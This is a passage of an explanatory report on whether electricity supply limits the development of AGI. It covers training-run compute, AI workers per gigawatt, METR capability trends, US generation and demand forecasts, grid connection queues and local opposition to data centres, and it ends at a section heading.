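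A 4 GW site may not devote all its power to one training run. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. But a single run can also use several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch has sketched a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to spreading a run that widely.

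A developer could do nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days with Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and about 1.3 × 10²⁸ with Meta Hyperion's 3.7 million. If training AGI takes no more than that, companies already have enough electricity or are building the sites that will supply it. If it takes 100 times more, they will need several more years of growth, better chips or better algorithms.

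### How many AI workers could a gigawatt run?

Once a model is trained, its electricity use depends on how much work people give it. The International Energy Agency estimates that an agent uses around 50 watt-hours to reason through a task. At that rate, a gigawatt supplied all year is enough for about 175 billion tasks.

To convert tasks into workers, we assume that a full-time human works 2,000 hours a year and that an AI worker does as much work per hour as a person. The number of AI workers a gigawatt can support then depends on how much energy AI uses to do an hour of human work. There is no definitive published figure for this, so the table shows results under four assumptions.

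| An hour of human work takes | Energy | Full-time workers per GW |
|---|---|---|
| One 50-watt-hour agent task | 0.05 kWh | 88 million |
| Ten such tasks | 0.5 kWh | 8.8 million |
| One H100 and its share of the site, for an hour | 1.4–1.75 kWh | 2.5–3.1 million |
| Eight H100s, for an hour | 11–14 kWh | 310,000–390,000 |

The first row probably understates how much electricity AGI would need. A single request may replace only a few minutes of work, agents fail and start again, and other agents may have to check the results. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work might also be larger than the models behind the 50-watt-hour estimate.

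The last row is probably too pessimistic. A large model occupies many chips, but those chips serve many users at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. An hour of chip time can therefore replace several hours of human time. Newer chips also do more work for the same energy.

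About 160 million people have jobs in the United States. Running that many AI workers would take less than 2 GW on the first assumption, 50 to 65 GW on the third, and 400 to 500 GW on the last, which is nearly everything American power plants produce. Whether a country could run AGI throughout its economy depends on how much power each AI worker would need, which nobody has measured.

Even a few million AI workers would matter a great deal. The 145,000 chips in the training example could later run one AI worker each, day and night. Those workers would be equivalent to about 635,000 people working full time. A quarter of a gigawatt would be enough to run the large numbers of AI researchers that Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion needs. Their experiments would also need chips, and could easily take more power than the researchers themselves.

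The current split of AI's electricity between training models and running them (inference) is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power, which is a smaller share for inference than Our World in Data's comparison suggests. Companies can find power for inference more easily than for one enormous training run because inference can be spread across many small sites.

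### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so a gigawatt would supply 50 million brains. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours from birth to age 20, and training Grok 4 used an estimated total of nearly 90,000 times as much. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible without gigawatts. Anyone who says AGI will always need more power than the country has must therefore explain why computers could never come close to the brain's efficiency.

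But the brain's efficiency doesn't show that current methods can match it. A neuron stores and processes information in the same place, and most neurons aren't firing at any moment. A chip spends much of its energy moving data between memory and processors. Brains also learn from far less text than language models do, and nobody knows how to reproduce that.

Evolution had already shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. The 3.5 megawatt-hour figure leaves that out, just as the figure for a training run leaves out the failed experiments that came before it. An engineer who knows that a 20-watt design exists still has to find one, which may take a great deal of computing.

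The energy gap between AI and the brain may be much smaller for running AI than for training it. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of thought. If a 50-watt-hour agent task really did replace an hour of human work, the agent would use two and a half times as much energy as the brain. If it took one H100 to replace each worker, the agent would use 70 to 90 times as much. Most of the brain's advantage seems to be in learning, which is also what AI developers know least about how to match.

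### What AI can do with today's power

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The record for power at a single data center rose only about fourfold over the same 20 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it suggests that ability has been growing much faster than power.

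The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's older data to allow for errors in the task times for humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

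Forecasters have also had trouble predicting time horizons. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra called that guess much too conservative because a new model had already reached 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The 27 hours measured in November was close to the original guess, although it was measured on harder tasks.

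A model with a 27-hour horizon may still be unable to do 27 hours of a professional's job. METR designs its tasks so that people can do them without background on the project and a computer can check most of the answers. Real work depends on earlier conversations, knowledge of the people involved, and unwritten goals. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

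METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the newest models' test designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

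Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real job. It gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas and tended to stop at their first attempt.

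By the standard of skilled humans, these results suggest that AGI hasn't arrived but may not be far off. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, set a slightly lower standard, which is to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met it, and that its gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

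### How soon, and with how much power?

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In that update, Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. Simple extrapolations of recent trends suggested that the superhuman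 researcher would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

This forecast calls for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate that the forecast relies on heavily. Lifland and colleagues also could not establish why their model had been so wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the corrected version. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar changes of mind by others, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress very soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

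Others think the evidence points to a longer wait. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on real work would take about a year and a half to grow that much if they doubled every 3.6 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly, so the delay could be far longer.

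Neither camp's evidence supports the claim that AGI needs far more power than exists. If the AI Futures Project is right, developers will train a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at sites that are already running or under construction, the largest of which will draw a few gigawatts. Its forecast assumes that compute keeps growing until then, so it doesn't imply that AGI could be built with the power companies had in November 2026.

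If Naam is right, AGI is further away, but the weaknesses he and others describe don't seem to come from a lack of electricity. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check their answers immediately. A computer can't do that for a choice of research direction, and the result may take months to judge. More electricity would let a company run more attempts, but the company would still need a way to tell which ones were good.

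Power could still be decisive if some of the missing abilities appear only in much larger models. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the intelligence explosion, takes this possibility seriously in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He accepts that AI will soon automate AI research, and he thinks Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute must hold progress back. But a shortage could still start to matter later, and some of the best new algorithms may work only at a scale nobody has yet tried. In that case, AI researchers could reach the limit of what they can learn on existing clusters and have to wait for bigger ones.

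## How much electricity can the United States spare for AI?

For most of the year the United States has far more generating capacity than it needs, but it has little to spare on the hottest summer evenings. Those peaks in demand last only a few hours, so an electricity user that could switch off during them would have much more power available.

### What the country has

The country's 1,281 GW of power plants produce about 506 GW on average, which came to 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to EIA. Gas supplied about 41% of that, nuclear 18%, coal 17%, and renewables 24%. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026 and 4,595 TWh, or about 525 GW on average, for 2027.

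Demand in the Lower 48 states reached a record 759 GW on July 29, 2025, 14 GW above the previous year's record, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July*. Demand may have gone even higher in the summer of 2026. EEI's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking*, a release from the trade group for investor-owned utilities, reports record output of nearly 101 TWh for the week ending July 4, an average of about 600 GW.

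The United States has about 900 GW of plants that can run on demand, around 140 GW more than the 759 GW peak. Some of those plants will be under repair, and operators keep others in reserve in case a large plant fails. Total capacity exceeds the peak by more than 500 GW, but most of that margin isn't available when demand peaks. About 310 GW of the total is wind and solar, and peaks tend to come around 6 p.m., when the sun is getting low. Roughly 70 GW more is mostly batteries and pumped-water storage, which operators have to charge first.

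Hot weather also cuts supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026) cites research showing that extreme heat can reduce the efficiency of some gas turbines by 25%, and warns that drought could affect up to 4.5 GW of hydropower on the Colorado River. The commission's staff expected every region to have enough power in a normal summer, but thought New England, western Texas and the Northwest could run short in extreme weather. Spare plants elsewhere may not help, because the lines between regions have limited capacity and a heat wave may cover several regions at once.

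### What data centers and AI use

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity, excluding cryptocurrency mining. That is an average draw of about 22 GW.

Other estimates for 2024 are similar. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* lists 183 TWh from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and 177 to 192 TWh from EPRI. A report covered by Canary Media gives a much higher figure, nearly 313 TWh in a year. If that figure is for 2025, American use would have had to grow by more than 60% in a year from the Berkeley Lab estimate. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts worldwide growth in 2025 at 17%, so the higher figure probably covers something broader.

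AI's share is smaller and less certain. Our World in Data's rough estimate for 2025 is 2% of US electricity, which comes to about 84 TWh, or an average of about 10 GW. Ostrovsky put it at "a few percent" in mid-2026, compared with 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting. AI's electricity use is growing much faster than either. The IEA found that AI-focused data centers worldwide used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

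### New plants in 2026 and 2027

As of February 2026, developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity that year, up from 53 GW in 2025, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The plan included 43.4 GW of solar, but EIA's November forecast implies that only about 31 GW of solar will be added in 2026. The table uses the later figures where they exist. Its estimates of average output assume that plants added in 2025 and 2026 perform like existing ones.

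| Type | Added in 2026 | Added in 2027 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 31 GW | 40 GW | 14–18 GW |
| Batteries | 22 GW | 26 GW | None |
| Wind | 10 GW | 10 GW | About 7 GW |
| Gas | 6.3 GW | No separate forecast | About 2.5 GW from the 2026 plants |

Nearly 150 GW of new capacity would therefore produce only about 25 GW on average. Over the same two years, owners plan to close 13 GW of coal plants, which run at about half their capacity on average. EIA expects total annual generation to rise by 170 TWh between 2025 and 2027, which is equivalent to about 19 GW of continuous output.

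In an earlier EIA forecast, adding nearly 70 GW of solar capacity, a 49% increase, would raise yearly solar output from 290 to 424 TWh. The extra output averages about 15 GW, though farms that open late in 2027 will contribute little until 2028.

Average output understates the value of batteries. They use slightly more electricity than they return, but they can store solar power at midday and release it at 6 p.m., when the grid needs it most. EIA counted nearly 52 GW of battery capacity in mid-2026. Batteries would help a grid through an evening when power is short, but not through a windless week in winter.

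Gas plants could run for as long as they have fuel, but few will open soon. Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year* cites EIA data showing that total fossil and nuclear capacity will fall by 3.1 GW by the end of June 2027. Developers have responded to expected demand. The American Public Power Association's *America’s Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) reports that gas capacity under development rose 62% from 2024 to 2025. Most of it will presumably come online later in the decade.

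### Forecasts for 2030

The best-known forecasts of data center demand in 2030 look further apart than they are, because they count different things.

| Forecast | Date | What it counts | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrovsky, for Epoch AI | July 2026 | All US AI data centers | 100 GW |
| CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, fastest scenario | Early 2025 | Added demand from generative AI | 84 GW |
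| Department of Energy survey | July 2025 | Added demand from data centers, in other people's forecasts | 35–108 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, for Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | All US data centers | 649 TWh, or 74 GW on average (range 521–843 TWh) |
| IEA, as listed by Mytton | April 2025 | All US data centers | 426 TWh, or 49 GW on average |
| EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) | 2026 | All US data centers | About 380–790 TWh, or 43–90 GW on average |

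Ostrovsky's figure is extrapolated from the recent growth in data centers' power needs. Epoch AI has no obvious stake in the electricity business, but extrapolating demand cannot show whether anyone will be able to supply the power.

CSIS bases its estimate of power demand on investment. It projects how much money will be invested, how many chips that money would buy as prices fall, and how much power those chips would need as they become more efficient. In its fastest scenario, investment keeps growing at its recent pace for eight years or more, as in the decades when electricity and steel remade American industry. In its other two scenarios, the boom ends after two or five years. CSIS was writing for policymakers who want American dominance in AI, which gives it some reason to stress how much the country must build.

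The fastest scenario requires $2.35 trillion of spending by 2030. That no longer looks extravagant, since Citigroup expects large technology companies to spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

The Department of Energy collected forecasts and did not make its own. Its report argued against closing old power plants, and high demand strengthens that argument.

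Like the IEA, Smith and colleagues estimate how many servers will be in use, multiply by the power each one draws, and add cooling. EPRI instead starts from data centers that are operating, under construction or announced, and estimates how many will be finished. The utilities that fund EPRI can earn money by building to meet new demand. EPRI's latest range is 60% higher than its previous one.

### Why the forecasts differ

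Some of the disagreement comes from reporting the same forecast in different ways. Berkeley Lab's central forecast of 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would need 148 GW of grid connections to use that much electricity. Owners typically use only about half the capacity they request, partly because they allow for backup equipment and maintenance. Utilities don't necessarily need to build 148 GW of power plants, but they must be ready to deliver more than the 74 GW average.

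Berkeley Lab and the IEA used similar methods, and much of the gap between their estimates comes from chip supply, for which Berkeley Lab had newer shipment data. Berkeley Lab expects 19 million AI chips to ship in 2030, up from 7 million in 2024. Existing orders cover the next six months to two years, and it says forecasts beyond that are much less certain. If American data centers installed 15% fewer chips, their electricity use in 2030 would fall to 578 TWh.

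CSIS more boldly assumes that companies could buy the equivalent of 159 million H100s in 2030. This would take 15% to 50% of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. The forecast would fail if a war cut off Taiwan. Less dramatic shortages matter too, and the IEA reports that the memory used in AI chips is scarce and will probably remain so through at least the end of 2027.

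How heavily chips are used affects electricity use even more than how many there are. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, servers running finished models will use an average of 20% of their computing capability, and that an idle server will draw 20% of its rated power. Changing both figures to 30% raises the forecast from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. If people give AI agents much more work, electricity use could therefore rise faster than you would expect from chip sales.

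Forecasts based on projects can overstate demand, because a developer looking for the quickest grid connection may apply to several utilities for one data center, and each utility may count it. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, has 70 GW of data centers waiting to connect, according to *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026). That is more than three times what all American data centers used on average in 2024, and Dominion's customers cannot plausibly build it all by 2030.

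Epoch AI and IEA also disagree about whether the boom will slow. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) expects the electricity used by AI-focused data centers worldwide to triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional ones grows by 40%. If American AI use tripled from its estimated 10 GW, it would reach 30 GW, less than a third of Ostrovsky's 100 GW. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If the 2025 rate continued, AI would use around 75 GW by 2030, and more at full load. Ostrovsky's figure is thus close to what would happen if growth didn't slow. IEA thinks shortages of chips, grid equipment and connections make such fast growth less likely before 2030, though it sees room for more afterward.

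### Have the sceptics been right?

Around 2000, Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher formerly at Berkeley Lab, helped debunk a claim that the internet would soon use half of American electricity. In 2025 Koomey and Amory Lovins, a founder of the clean energy group RMI, warned against repeating that mistake with AI. They argued that utilities were relying on speculative and duplicated requests for power, and that better chips and software would hold down demand. Lovins also feared that customers would pay for power plants nobody needed.

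They seem to have been right about the requests. The Texas grid operator was auditing data centers' connection proposals in August 2026, according to EIA, even as demand there reached record levels. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that 50% to 60% of data center projects would probably miss their planned dates. Smith and colleagues also lowered their estimates of past electricity use, mainly because fewer AI chips had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than earlier data suggested.

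National demand has also grown more slowly than some forecasts predicted. EIA's November 2025 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* expected electricity sales to rise by 2.4% that year, but they rose by about 2.1%. The forecast of national demand behind Berkeley Lab's percentages looks much too high. Smith and colleagues say data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity. They take the national total, about 5,500 TWh, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Americans used 4,195 TWh in 2025, so demand would have to grow by more than 5% a year to reach that total. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* expects an increase of a little over 420 TWh in five years, less than 2% a year. On that forecast, 649 TWh would be 14% of the total.

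The 2026 data give less support to the idea that efficiency will keep demand flat. IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. Total energy use still rose quickly because more people used AI and because agents and video take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Mytton, who also doubts the highest forecasts, explains why the 2010s may be a poor guide to future electricity use. Demand for computing grew rapidly then, but electricity use rose slowly because companies were moving their work from inefficient server rooms into large modern data centers. AI companies started in modern data centers, so they can't make the same saving. Mytton still expects the cost of electricity and chips to push developers toward efficiency, and estimates that data centers will use roughly 400 to 600 TWh in total around the end of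 the decade.

Forecasters have also underestimated demand. Early in 2026, EIA expected generation to grow by 1.1% that year, but by November it expected 2.7%, citing commercial demand and a hot summer. Its forecasts for 2027 also vary. In July, EIA expected Americans to use 4,399 TWh, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). In another forecast, reported by the Arizona Daily Star, EIA expected 4,349 TWh and mentioned a pause in connecting Texas data centers. The 50 TWh difference could power nearly 6 GW of data centers all year.

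The sceptics make a strong case against taking utilities' lists at face value, but their case against rapid growth in AI's own demand has weakened. A forecast like Berkeley Lab's or the IEA's seems a better basis for planning than either the connection queues or the experience of the 2010s.

### Cutting demand at the peak

Utilities have to build enough plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If a data center is a flexible load, meaning it can cut back during those hours, existing plants may be able to supply it for the rest of the year.

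*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much room this would create. They added a constant block of new demand to past hourly demand in each of 22 large US grid areas, which are among the country's largest. They assumed the new users cut back whenever the total would have exceeded the area's previous seasonal peak, and calculated how large the block could be if those users gave up only a set share of their yearly electricity. At a share of 0.25%, there was room for 76 GW of new demand, which Ostrovsky notes is close to some estimates of data center demand in 2030.

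Data centers would give up little electricity because peaks are rare. Cutting a data center's annual use by a quarter of one percent would mean shutting it down completely for 22 hours a year or running it at half power for 44. Across all 76 GW, the cut would be less than 2 TWh a year out of about 666 TWh.

But the 76 GW is an upper limit under favorable assumptions. The study didn't test whether transmission lines could carry the power to particular sites, or whether enough power plants would be working whenever the data centers were running. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, while developers want much of it in a few places, such as northern Virginia. Air conditioners, factories and electric cars can use it too. National peak demand rose by 14 GW between 2024 and 2025.

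Data centers may also find it hard to cut back on request. Idle chips are expensive, and customers still expect answers at 6 p.m. on a hot day. Ostrovsky points out that companies short of power would already be cutting back on request if it were easy. Batteries could help by letting a data center draw less from the grid without stopping its chips. Many will have batteries anyway, because an AI data center's power draw can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have perhaps 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

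A heat wave in July 2026 partly tested the idea. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million customers in and around the mid-Atlantic states, paid large electricity users to cut their demand. Measured demand peaked at about 162 GW on July 2, just below the 2006 record of 165 GW. PJM later estimated that the peak would have been 168 GW, about 6 GW higher, without the cuts, as Micek (2026) reported for S&P Global.

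The federal government had also authorized PJM to order data centers to switch to their backup generators, but PJM never did, according to Storrow. The episode shows that paying users to cut back works on a large scale. It provides little evidence on whether AI data centers can also cut back, or whether a grid could count on them for cuts ten times as large.

### A 10 GW training run and a 100 GW industry

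The table compares a 10 GW training run and a 100 GW AI industry with American supply, assuming each runs at full power all year. The last row uses EIA's forecast for growth in generation over 2026 and 2027, about 85 TWh a year.

| | 10 GW training run | 100 GW AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 88 TWh | 876 TWh |
| Share of 2025 generation | 2% | 20% |
| Share of the 2025 peak | 1.3% | 13% |
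| Years of growth in generation needed | 1 | 10 |

The United States can spare enough electricity for the training run. If the run drew 10 GW for 100 days, it would use 24 TWh, about 0.5% of the country's annual generation. The hard part would be delivering that much power to the right sites.

Expected growth in generation would not cover the 100 GW industry. AI already uses about 10 GW, so it would need another 90 GW by 2030. At the pace EIA expects, average output would grow by less than 50 GW between 2025 and 2030, and homes, factories and other data centers will use some of that. Berkeley Lab's central forecast has data centers using 457 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, which would take up most of the growth in generation over those six years at the same pace.

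Existing plants could supply much of the missing energy if they ran more often. In 2025, gas plants produced only about 40% of what they could have. Getting another 90 GW from them would raise that to about 58% and require over 40% more gas. This would work in most hours of the year, but on the hottest evenings most of those plants are already running. The country would then need up to 90 GW from new plants and batteries, or from data centers whose operators agree to switch them off.

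## Why do data centers wait years for power?

The United States has electricity to spare in most hours, but a data center can use only what the wires at its site can carry. Every line and transformer has a limit, and a large new user changes the flow of power through all the lines around it. Grid operators already run expensive plants near customers because the lines from cheaper plants are full. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

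Utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably, as the grid consultant Rob Gramlich explains in Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). A shortage is therefore more likely to cause long waits than blackouts. New power plants also wait for connections, so a data center may have to wait for its own connection or for that of the plant meant to supply it.

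### How a connection gets made

Power plants follow a federal procedure that dates from 2003, while utilities and states have mostly handled large users in their own ways. The steps are broadly similar:

1. **Application.** The developer names a site and an amount of power, pays a deposit and often has to prove that it controls the land.
2. **Study of power flows.** Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they work out what to upgrade.
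3. **Assignment of costs.** The operator tells the developer what the upgrades will cost and how much of that it must pay. The developer can then withdraw or sign an agreement.
4. **Construction.** The utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrades.

Many projects withdraw at the third step. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) reports that connection costs were 5% to 10% of the total for completed solar farms, but 20% to 40% for those that withdrew.

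The study looks at the worst hours, so a project may wait years for upgrades that the grid needs only a few hours a year. Texas lets power plants connect before the upgrades are finished if they accept output cuts when lines are full. According to Works in Progress, this is a large part of why Texas has the fastest queue in the country. Other regions offer a similar option, but 87% of proposed capacity there waits for a full connection, because only fully connected plants qualify for payments for being available at peak demand.

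### Why the queues fill up

Operators traditionally charged little to study requests and took them in the order they arrived. A place in the queue could become valuable, so developers applied before they had customers, or applied in several places for one project. Of the power plant capacity for which developers requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to Berkeley Lab data reported by the American Public Power Association.

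Withdrawals also delay the projects that stay. Suppose one plant needs a new line, and engineers study the next plant in the queue assuming that the line will exist. If the first plant drops out, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to study the second plant again. In one extreme case, a wind farm was already operating when a new study raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million. Longer waits and less predictable costs encourage developers to file more speculative requests, which makes the queue even longer.

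The same thing is now happening with data centers. In September 2026, Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests from data centers for 293 GW, almost nine times its system's record peak, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Texas has started to sort the serious requests from the rest. Oncor put forward 45 GW of large users, including 10 GW already running, and the state's grid operator accepted them pending an audit in December.

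### How long the waits are

The median power plant that opened in 2005 had waited less than 20 months after its request to connect to the grid. By 2023, the median wait was 55 months. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the 2025 wait at 60 months. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, a company that compiles queue data with Berkeley Lab, puts it at 66 months but finds that it fell to about 58 months for plants that opened in the first half of 2026.

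That fall is weak evidence about recent reforms, since a typical plant in the 2026 group applied in 2021. The median can also change because different kinds of plants are opening. The time developers spend in the queue before giving up is better evidence. Those who gave up in early 2026 had spent a median of 21 months there, down from 35 months in 2025, so weak projects are leaving sooner.

Figures for large users are patchier and come mostly from industry:

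- The property firm JLL put the average wait for a grid connection at four years in 2025, according to Energy Central's *Data centers could tally $1T in new builds by 2030*.
- The consultancy KPMG, which surveyed 100 senior leaders in April 2026, reports delays of up to four years. Some developers wait years for power after their buildings are finished, KPMG adds.
- Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, gives an average of seven years for a 100-megawatt connection in the territory of Dominion, the Virginia utility. The figure is a market research firm's reading of Dominion's plans.

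JLL's average and KPMG's maximum are both about four years, perhaps because a "delay" can mean time lost beyond the date a utility first promised. Even so, a wait that long is at least twice the time it takes to build one of the largest data centers.

### Lines, transformers, turbines and electricians

More than 40% of power projects withdraw even after signing an agreement. In August 2026 PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, said that projects totaling 51 GW had signed agreements, but many were not being built or were held up by state permits and supply shortages, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

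New transmission lines take longest, a decade according to Quartz (2026). Much of that time is spent choosing a route, getting permits from each state and dealing with landowners who object. Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* reports that the country has built an average of 560 miles of new lines a year since 2020, down from more than 1,300 a year in the 2010s.

A connection needs transformers, which raise or lower voltage, at both ends. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order, and in 2025 buyers typically waited two to three years for them. Large gas turbines were even harder to get. Some manufacturers quoted waits of five years or more for new orders that year, and demand has grown since. The gas capacity waiting to connect reached 305 GW in June 2026, up 66% in 18 months. Aschenbrenner's estimate that gas plants take about two years to build holds only for a developer who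 already has turbines on the way.

Skilled workers are also scarce. An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, so raising pay today will add few electricians before 2030. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) finds that shortages of labor and equipment threaten even well-known projects backed by large technology companies. Gramlich says utilities also "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after about 25 years of little growth in demand.

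### Do data centers raise other people's bills?

The dispute is fiercest in PJM's territory, which runs from New Jersey to Chicago. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. The cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and the higher payments were still raising prices in early 2026.

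PJM's two most recent auctions each fell more than 6.6 GW short of what it needed for reliability, even though prices were at the maximum that regulators allow. Critics blame data centers, which PJM expects to account for about 30 GW of the 32 GW growth in its peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

Others blame slow growth in supply. About 15 GW of power plants have closed in PJM's territory since 2022, while many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited in its queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of those projects had been connected.

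Both explanations can be true, because when supply is tight, a small change in either supply or demand can move the price a lot. The 63% estimate shows that faster connections would have helped, but data centers may also have had a substantial effect.

Cornell University researchers estimated that in 2025 data centers raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Arshad. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 17% rise would add roughly 5% to 9% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on. The researchers also found that data centers in four grids paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that came with their growth.

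The case for data centers is that a large customer helps pay for the existing grid. KPMG warns that if the largest users left, utilities would find it harder to fund improvements. But other customers benefit only if a data center pays for the upgrades it causes and stays long enough to cover their cost. If the data center never opens, those customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

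Much of the argument is therefore about who should carry that risk. Consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order in June 2026 did not settle who pays for grid upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department has pressed PJM to track which projects go ahead, so that PJM can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who made them necessary (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

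The evidence supports the critics where supply is tight and data centers cluster. It doesn't support a single figure for the whole country.

### Moratoria and votes

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The result probably overstates national opposition, because such measures tend to appear where people are already angry. But a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

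Some places have gone further and adopted moratoria, which stop new projects for a set time. A developer blocked by one county can try another, but it will usually need a new application and study, and may lose its place in the queue. Statewide moratoria, which KPMG lists among the pressures on developers, are harder to avoid, especially for a company that wants to build near its existing sites.

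Public anger also complicates attempts to fix the queues. Many states and utilities are introducing contracts that make large users commit money early. Martucci's *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (2026) identifies the public backlash and the profit utilities make from new construction as obstacles to these efforts.

### What the government has done

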